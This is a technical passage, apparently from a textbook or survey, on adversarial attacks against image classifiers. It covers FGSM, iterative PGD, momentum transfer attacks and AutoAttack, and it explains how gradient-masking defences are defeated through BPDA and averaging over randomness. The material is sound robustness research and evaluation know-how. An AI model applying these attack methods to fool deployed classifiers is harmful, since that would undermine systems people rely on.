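The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, computes the gradient once and takes a single step to the edge of the region allowed by the chosen norm and radius. It requires the least computation of any gradient attack, with only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The earlier search by Szegedy and colleagues ran an optimiser separately for every image, which made training on adversarial examples impractical.

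### Derivation

Let $g=\nabla_xL(x)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FGSM replaces the loss with its linear forecast, $L(x)+\delta^\top g$, and maximises that within an $L_\infty$ radius of $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i g_i.$$

Every pixel has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $\delta_i=\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $-\epsilon$. The solution and the predicted rise in the loss are therefore

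$$\delta^*=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \delta^{*\top}g=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i|=\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1.$$

A pixel with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a large gradient.

An $L_2$ ball gives a different answer because all the pixels share one limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\delta^\top g$ is at most $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points along the gradient:

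$$\delta^*=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

With two pixels, a gradient of (3, −4) and a radius of 0.1, the $L_\infty$ step is (0.1, −0.1) and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.7. The $L_2$ step is (0.06, −0.08), with a predicted rise of 0.5.

For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss computed for the desired class $y^*$, so the sign in front of $\epsilon$ changes:

$$x^{adv}=x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(x,y^*)\big).$$

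Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, targeted either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability. They also tried a step that raises the entropy of the prediction, which is a simple underconfidence attack.

In every version, the attacker finally clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped $L_\infty$ step is still the best solution of the linear problem, since each pixel changes as much as the constraints allow. After an $L_2$ step, clipping leaves part of the radius unused, and the attacker could have changed other pixels more.

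*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) incorrectly gives the FGSM step as $\epsilon\nabla_xL$, without the sign function. Without the sign function, the size of the perturbation depends on the size of the gradient, so $\epsilon$ is no longer a radius. The 2014 paper and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) both include the sign function.

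### A worked example

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, here labelled 1 and −1. It computes one logit, $z=w^\top x+b$, and gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an input whose true class is 1, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and its gradient is

$$\nabla_xL=-(1-\sigma(z))\,w.$$

The factor in brackets is always positive, so the sign of the gradient is $-\mathrm{sign}(w)$ for every input of that class. FGSM then changes the logit by

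$$-\epsilon\,w^\top\mathrm{sign}(w)=-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

No perturbation within the radius can lower the logit further. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is therefore exact for this model, even though the loss is curved.

A linear classifier with four features, weights $w=(1,-2,0.5,1.5)$ and bias $b=0$ has a weight vector with an $L_1$ norm of 5. An attack with radius 0.1 therefore lowers the logit by 0.5, and one with radius 0.25 lowers it by 1.25.

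| Radius | Input | Logit | Probability of class 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | (0.35, 0.55, 0.25, 0.25) | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

At the smaller radius, the confidence drops but the label stays the same, while the larger radius flips the label. An $L_2$ step of length $\epsilon = 0.25$ would lower the logit by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 = 0.68$, too little to change the label.

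Without the sign function, a step with $\epsilon=0.25$ lowers the same model's logit by 0.50 instead of 1.25. If $b$ were 9, the logit would start at 10 and the unsigned step would lower it by less than 0.0001, because the gradient nearly vanishes when the model is that confident. The signed step would still lower it by 1.25, so an experimenter who left out the sign function could easily mistake high confidence for robustness.

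Training a logistic regression on its own worst-case inputs means minimising $\log\big(1+e^{\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y(w^\top x+b)}\big)$. The 2014 paper also multiplies the $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ term by $y$, which is correct only for $y=1$.

### The linearity explanation

If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$ over $n$ inputs, FGSM moves the logit by $\epsilon mn$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, this effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, provided $m$ stays the same. With 784 pixels, weights of ±0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the logit moves by 7.84. Random changes of ±0.1 to the same pixels typically move it by only about 0.28.

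Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because deep networks are too linear, and that designers make them this way so they are easy to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Other researchers had instead blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supported its linear explanation by varying $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction for one image of a 4. The logits changed almost piecewise linearly with $\epsilon$, and wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of it, so adversarial examples filled broad regions rather than rare pockets. This would also help explain why they transfer between models, since an attacker needs only a roughly correct direction. When a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit,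 they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

### The 2014 results

The original results included confidence, shown in the table as an average over the adversarial examples that the model got wrong. A *maxout* network is a deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

| Data | Model | Radius | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
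| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Maxout network trained on FGSM examples | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| MNIST | Shallow radial basis function network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 radius applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be compared directly with the now common 8/255. Two other MNIST tests used a radius of 0.25 and have no reported confidence values. In the first, the attack raised the error rate of logistic regression on 3s versus 7s from 1.6% to 99%. In the second, an ensemble of twelve maxout networks had a 91.1% error rate when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

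A higher error rate did not always mean higher confidence in the errors. The shallow softmax classifier made the most errors, but the maxout network was more confident in its errors. Adversarial training removed most of the mistakes, but the model was still 81.4% confident, on average, in the rest. The radial basis function network, which is confident only near learned centres, much like DUQ, responded as an uncertainty estimate should. Its average confidence was 60.6% on clean digits and 1.2% on the adversarial digits it got wrong. However, it was a poor classifier that generalised badly, and attempts to train deeper networks on the same principle failed.

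The paper doesn't report the maxout networks' average confidence on clean images, so these figures don't show whether the attack raised or lowered it. A high value may reflect a network that is confident about nearly everything. On pure Gaussian noise, the MNIST maxout network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried an early overconfidence attack on out-of-distribution inputs. They started from noise and took one gradient step to raise the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class, which worked in 75.3% of attempts on average.

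### The rival account: useful but non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. For them a *feature* is any function $f$ from an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

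$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal S}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A classifier trained in the ordinary way can learn to use any feature that helps it predict labels, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can reverse those patterns with a small perturbation.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether the patterns in adversarial perturbations predict the class of real images. Each CIFAR-10 training image was perturbed within an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 until a standard network assigned it to a different target class, then relabelled with that class. To a person, every image in the resulting training set looks mislabelled. When the targets were random, a new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, against 10% for guessing and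 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same new label, so that its visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and test accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of unaltered images.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes training images built to retain only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% under attack at an $L_2$ radius of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% under the same attack.

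Ilyas and colleagues accept that FGSM's success supports the linearity explanation, but consider that explanation insufficient because some adversarial examples violate local linearity and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a more direct test. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space, and a strict reading of the 2014 argument implies that an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and there were more region boundaries along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This rules out the strict reading, but it is weaker evidence against the looser claim that small effects add up, because the slope can change little along a path that crosses many boundaries.

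The two explanations are partly compatible. Linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes can have a large effect, and non-robust features explain why networks give weight to patterns that people don't see. Neither explanation is complete. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed without using non-robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as a separate kind, caused by blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

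A newer candidate explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing either superposition or robustness in toy models changed the other. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the 2019 account: adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer features to represent. Gorton and Lewis say there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

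### Where a single step falls short

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss at the original image, which becomes less accurate farther from that image. If the loss along the FGSM direction has an initial slope of 1 and a constant second derivative of −20, a step of length $t$ changes the loss by $t-10t^2$. The loss reaches its maximum at a step of 0.05, where it is 0.025 higher than at the original image, but a single step of 0.1 overshoots the maximum and returns the loss to its original value.

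On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that the network's error rate under FGSM stayed between 63% and 69% as the radius grew from 2/255 to 32/255. A one-step attack towards the least likely class even became weaker at a larger radius, with the network's accuracy rising from 27.2% at 8/255 to 29.5% at 16/255. A perfect attack could never do worse at the larger radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Repeating the least-likely-class step many times fooled the network in more than 99% of cases.

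The single step did have one advantage, which was that its examples transferred more often between two copies of the same architecture. At a radius of 16/255, 56% to 58% of successful FGSM examples transferred, compared with 13% to 15% for the repeated least-likely-class attack.

Kurakin and colleagues also discovered *label leaking*. They trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples and found that it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images with a perturbation size of 8/255. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. They attribute the result to FGSM computing its gradient from the true label and applying a simple, predictable change, so that the perturbation carries information about the label that the network learns to exploit. The effect vanished when they used an iterative attack or one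 that didn't use the true label. They recommend computing the FGSM gradient from the network's predicted label instead.

That may be only part of the cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use true labels. It also finds that after one-step adversarial training, the FGSM direction can lower the loss over a range of small radii, in which case the network scores well because the attack makes the inputs easier to classify correctly.

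Robustness learned from one-step examples can be just as misleading. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step least-likely-class examples. It kept 74.5% accuracy against the one-step attack at 8/255 but only 3.0% against the iterative version, hardly better than the 1.8% of an ordinary network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that a network can lower its loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface around each image so much that a linear approximation is useless. The training loss does not distinguish the second solution, called gradient masking, from robustness.

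### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM remained attractive for adversarial training because PGD, which repeats the gradient step and projects back into the ball each time, takes several times as much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training could work if each perturbation began at a random point in the ball. They also named its failure mode, *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the training data but still resists FGSM.

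Their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255, tested with 50 PGD steps and ten random restarts, show how narrow the margin is.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
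| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues suspected that the network collapsed because its training examples lacked variety. FGSM started from the original image changes each pixel by only $-\epsilon$, 0 or $\epsilon$, so the network may learn to resist only those values. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to find perturbations in the interior of the ball. As a remedy, they ran a five-step PGD attack on one small batch after each pass and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped.

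Later work has focused on the input gradient. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) adds a penalty, GradAlign, that encourages gradients at nearby points to have the same direction. It prevented the collapse at larger radii too, but required extra computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that before the collapse, the attack step already lowers the loss on a few training images, as it did in the 2017 work on label leaking. Penalising these cases prevented the collapse with little extra computation. *SORA* (2026) lists other remedies, including extra random noise and step sizes that adapt during training.

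Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the network during the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes it as almost complete forgetting of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, with the FGSM perturbation acting as a trigger that the network has learned to recognise. This explanation is close to Kurakin and colleagues' account of label leaking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weights drifting gradually in a direction that does not show up in the training loss. In that study, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data, with no consistent warning sign in the training logs.

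## Repeated gradient steps: the basic iterative method, PGD and AutoAttack

Iterative attacks recompute the gradient after every small step, so the linear approximation behind FGSM has to hold only over one step instead of the whole radius. They need more computation than FGSM, and they add settings that a tester can get wrong: the starting point, step size, number of steps and loss. Several defences looked strong for a year or two only because a tester had chosen one of these settings badly.

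### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into a loop, which they called the basic iterative method:

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(x_t,y))\big).$$

In each pass, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result. On a scale from 0 to 255, the clipping rule for value $i$ is

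$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x')_i=\min\{255,\;x_i+\epsilon,\;\max\{0,\;x_i-\epsilon,\;x'_i\}\}.$$

This rule enforces both the radius and the valid pixel range. It measures the radius from the original image $x$, not from the previous step, so the perturbation never exceeds $\epsilon$, however many steps the attacker takes.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one grey level per step and took $\min(\epsilon+4,\,1.25\epsilon)$ steps, with $\epsilon$ in grey levels, which gives 10 steps at a radius of 8/255 and 20 at 16/255. This rule of thumb lets a pixel reach the edge of its range with a few steps to spare. They compared the basic iterative method with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest radius, 2/255, and, as in their other ImageNet experiments, reduced it only a little further at radii up to 32/255. The basic iterative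 method reduced accuracy more than FGSM at radii below 48/255 but did not improve at larger radii.

The finer perturbations of iterative attacks are also more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), FGSM images survived this best and images from the iterated least-likely-class attack survived worst.

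### PGD, line by line

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is an old optimisation method that follows each gradient step with a return to the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack on classifiers. For an $L_\infty$ ball the update is the same as in the basic iterative method, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(x_t,y))\big).$$

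A full attack has five parts.

1. *Starting point.* Mądry and colleagues start at a uniformly random point in the ball, whereas the basic iterative method starts at the image itself.
2. *Step.* In an $L_\infty$ ball the attacker adds $\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient. In an $L_2$ ball they add a step of length $\alpha$ along the gradient.
3. *Projection.* The attacker moves the result to the nearest permitted point. For $L_\infty$ this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. For $L_2$ it means shrinking any perturbation that is too long to $\epsilon\,\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert_2$.
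4. *Repetition.* On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, they took 7 steps of 2/255 in training and up to 20 in testing.
5. *Restarts.* The attacker repeats everything from new random points and counts the image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together, because their product limits how far a pixel can move. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but its allowed range is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other. Twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by up to 40 grey levels, more than twice the CIFAR-10 range of 16.

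### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier has only two input values, and let $m$ be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the true one. The attack succeeds when $m$ is positive. Near one particular input,

$$m(\delta)=-0.4+\delta_1+2\delta_2-8\delta_2^2,\qquad \nabla m=(1,\;2-16\delta_2).$$

The radius is 0.3 in the $L_\infty$ norm. FGSM takes one step of 0.3, and the iterative attack takes steps of 0.15. Both start at the original input, to keep the arithmetic simple.

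| Point | $\delta$ | Gradient there | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | −0.40 |
| FGSM | (0.30, 0.30) | (1, −2.8) | −0.22 |
| Iterative, step 1 | (0.15, 0.15) | (1, −0.4) | −0.13 |
| Iterative, step 2 | (0.30, 0) | (1, 2) | −0.10 |
| Iterative, step 3 | (0.30, 0.15) after projection | (1, −0.4) | +0.02 |

The linear forecast for FGSM is a rise of 0.9, which would have been more than enough. The actual rise is only 0.18, because $m$ peaks at $\delta_2=0.125$ and FGSM goes far past the peak. The iterative attack also overshoots on its first step, but it turns back after recomputing the gradient. On the third step $\delta_1$ would reach 0.45, and the projection returns it to 0.30. The result is close to the best value in the ball, 0.025.

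A fourth step of the same size would undo the success. The second gradient entry is −0.4 there, so the step returns $\delta_2$ to 0 and $m$ to −0.10. With a fixed step size, the attack keeps jumping across the peak, and a tester who checks only the last image may record a failure. Keeping the best point found so far and shrinking the step would both help.

### Momentum and transfer

Iterative attacks beat FGSM on the network that supplies the gradients, but their perturbations transfer less well to other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, fixed much of this by stepping along an accumulated gradient instead of the current one:

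$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_xL(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_xL(x_t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{\epsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The attack starts from $g_0=0$ and the original image. Gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, and dividing each by its $L_1$ norm gives them equal weight. Setting $\mu=0$ gives the basic iterative method, and $\mu=1$ adds up all the gradients so far. Transfer was best with $\mu$ near 1. The attack takes $T$ steps of length $\epsilon/T$, so it cannot leave the ball.

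Dong and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly, with a radius of 16/255 and ten steps. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified when the perturbations came from Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
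| Basic iterative method | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| With momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Their explanation compares an attack to training. Different networks learn similar but not identical decision boundaries, so around any image there are small regions where only one network is wrong. An iterative attack can move into such a region and overfit to its source network. Momentum keeps the attack's direction steadier, which helps it avoid these regions. Two measurements fit this account. Successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum, and taking more steps reduced transfer for the plain attack but not for the momentum attack.

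Dong and colleagues also mention that steadier updates produce perturbations with a larger $L_2$ norm, which may by itself improve transfer. Their experiments don't separate the two effects.

Dong and colleagues fooled unseen networks more often when they attacked several networks at once by averaging their logits. Perturbations computed on three networks fooled a fourth, Inception v3, in 87.9% of cases with momentum and 72.1% without. Perturbations computed on six networks fooled one held-out adversarially trained network in 40.3% of cases. The method won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017. A black-box test that uses only plain PGD on a substitute model can therefore make a defence look safer than it is.

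### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss. The inner maximisation in that problem is the attacker's task and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. Mądry and colleagues alternate between the two on each batch of images:

$$\delta^*\approx\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

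PGD supplies $\delta^*$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The second step treats $\delta^*$ as a constant, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for continuously differentiable losses, where the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Networks with ReLU units do not meet that condition, and PGD only approximates the maximum, so the theorem motivates the step but does not prove it valid here. In practice, the worst-case training loss fell steadily.

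If the loss is small for every permitted perturbation, no permitted attack can succeed. PGD can support this guarantee only if it gets close to the true maximum, and one would expect it to get stuck on such an irregular function. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from up to 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, so PGD was finding many different maxima of similar height. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

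From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that the loss could have an isolated, much higher maximum that gradient methods rarely find.

Their two networks, tested at the radii they were trained for, gave these accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
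|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

For comparison, FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an MNIST network without adversarial training from 99.2% to 6.4%. The success of adversarial training also depended on network size. When trained against PGD, the smallest MNIST networks learned only to predict the same class for every image, even though ordinary training gave them good accuracy.

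The 20 restarts in the table lowered MNIST accuracy by almost three points, even though the losses were clustered. This can happen because a small difference in loss decides whether the label flips when an image is close to the boundary. The conjecture has held up fairly well for these two networks. In 2020, Croce and Hein lowered the reported accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04% and that of the MNIST network from 89.62% to 88.50%. However, their strongest single attack on MNIST used no gradients.

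### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

The cross-entropy loss itself can disable a gradient attack. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_xL=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_xz_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_xz_i.$$

When the probability of the true class is close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to 0. A sign step ignores the gradient's size, so small gradients don't affect it, but a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero stays unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic $e^{-104}$ rounds to zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero once the true class leads every other class by about 104 in the logits.

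Multiplying all the logits by a large constant increases the top logit's lead over the others without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, and 100 steps of PGD achieved very little against it. When they used temperature scaling, dividing the logits by a constant before attacking, PGD found many more adversarial examples. The network's apparent robustness had therefore come largely from its extreme confidence.

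Saturation is one form of *gradient masking*, in which a model's gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examines nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were said to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical certificate, and finds that seven relied on masking. It identifies three causes of masking and shows how to get around each.

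- *Shattered gradients* come from a step that is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Rounding pixels to a few grey levels, for instance, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real step on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, a technique called BPDA.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from a network that is itself random, or that transforms its input at random first. The attacker averages over the randomness.
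- *Exploding or vanishing gradients* often come from defences that run a network many times, with each output serving as the next input. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through the whole loop.

Averaging over random passes replaces the gradient of one pass with an estimate of the gradient of the expected loss:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[L_r(x)\big]\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla_xL_{r_s}(x),$$

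where $r$ stands for the random choices in a pass. The technique, *Expectation over Transformation*, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used it to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. In that case $r$ was the viewpoint.

When a defence is random, averaging the gradient over more passes makes its sign more likely to be correct. Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 0.1 across passes, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A single pass gives the correct sign 54% of the time, an average of 20 passes 67%, and an average of 1,000 passes 99.9%. Croce and Hein used 20 passes, which was enough to lower the robust accuracy of one randomised CIFAR-10 defence from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%, and that of a version without adversarial training from 40.8% to 18.2%. Monte Carlo dropout is also random at test time, so attacks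 on it face noisy gradients too.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls hardness inversion, in which black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, a strong indication of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list it among five warning signs. The other four are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, that attacks with no limit on the radius still fail on some images, that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not, and that a larger radius does not increase the success rate.

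Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Any of the five signs indicates a problem, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case of masking. They are concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network, which often get most of their robustness from masked gradients.

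### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers don't have to choose settings. It runs four attacks with fixed parameters, and two of them are based on Auto-PGD, an improved version of PGD.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball, and halves it when progress stalls. It checks progress at fixed points, which for a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

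1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the whole ball, and the smaller later ones refine the best result. Each update also includes momentum, weighting the new step by 0.75 and the previous movement by 0.25. In the two-dimensional example above, these rules would stop the attack from jumping back and forth across the peak, and it would keep the successful point in any case.

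The second change is to the loss. Sort the logits from largest to smallest as $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge z_{\pi_3}\ge\dots$. The *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The DLR loss is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. Logits of (10, 6, 2) with the first class true give −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 still gives −0.5, although the cross-entropy gradient would then be zero. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the loss either. Ignoring scale lets the DLR loss avoid saturation, but it also makes the loss useless for attacking confidence, because temperature scaling changes the confidence without changing the loss.

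Croce and Hein compared the algorithms and losses on 43 networks. For ordinary PGD, they used the setting that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, average accuracy | Auto-PGD, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner's logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by four to five and a half points, while the adaptive step size lowered it by one or two, so changing the loss is the better choice for a tester who has time for only one of them.

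The four attacks in the ensemble are quite different from one another:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss looks for any wrong label.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss tries, one after another, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, also targeted at nine classes, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and counts as successful if this lies within the radius.
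- Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, with 5,000 queries per image.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. At each step the attacker picks a random square patch of the image, changes the perturbation inside it while keeping the perturbation's size close to the allowed radius, queries the model, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The method never computes a gradient, so gradient masking does not affect it. On ImageNet it needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier black-box attack under the $L_\infty$ limit.

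AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If $A_a$ is the accuracy that remains under attack $a$ alone, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{share of images on which every attack fails}\;\le\;\min_aA_a.$$

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a failed search does not prove that an image has no adversarial example. Adding attacks can only lower the measured accuracy, and on a deterministic network it never falls below the true value.

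The next table, with figures from Croce and Hein, shows why the attacks need to differ. It includes the two networks by Mądry and colleagues, as well as CIFAR-10 defences by Pang and colleagues (2020), Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). All values are accuracies in percent.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
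|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

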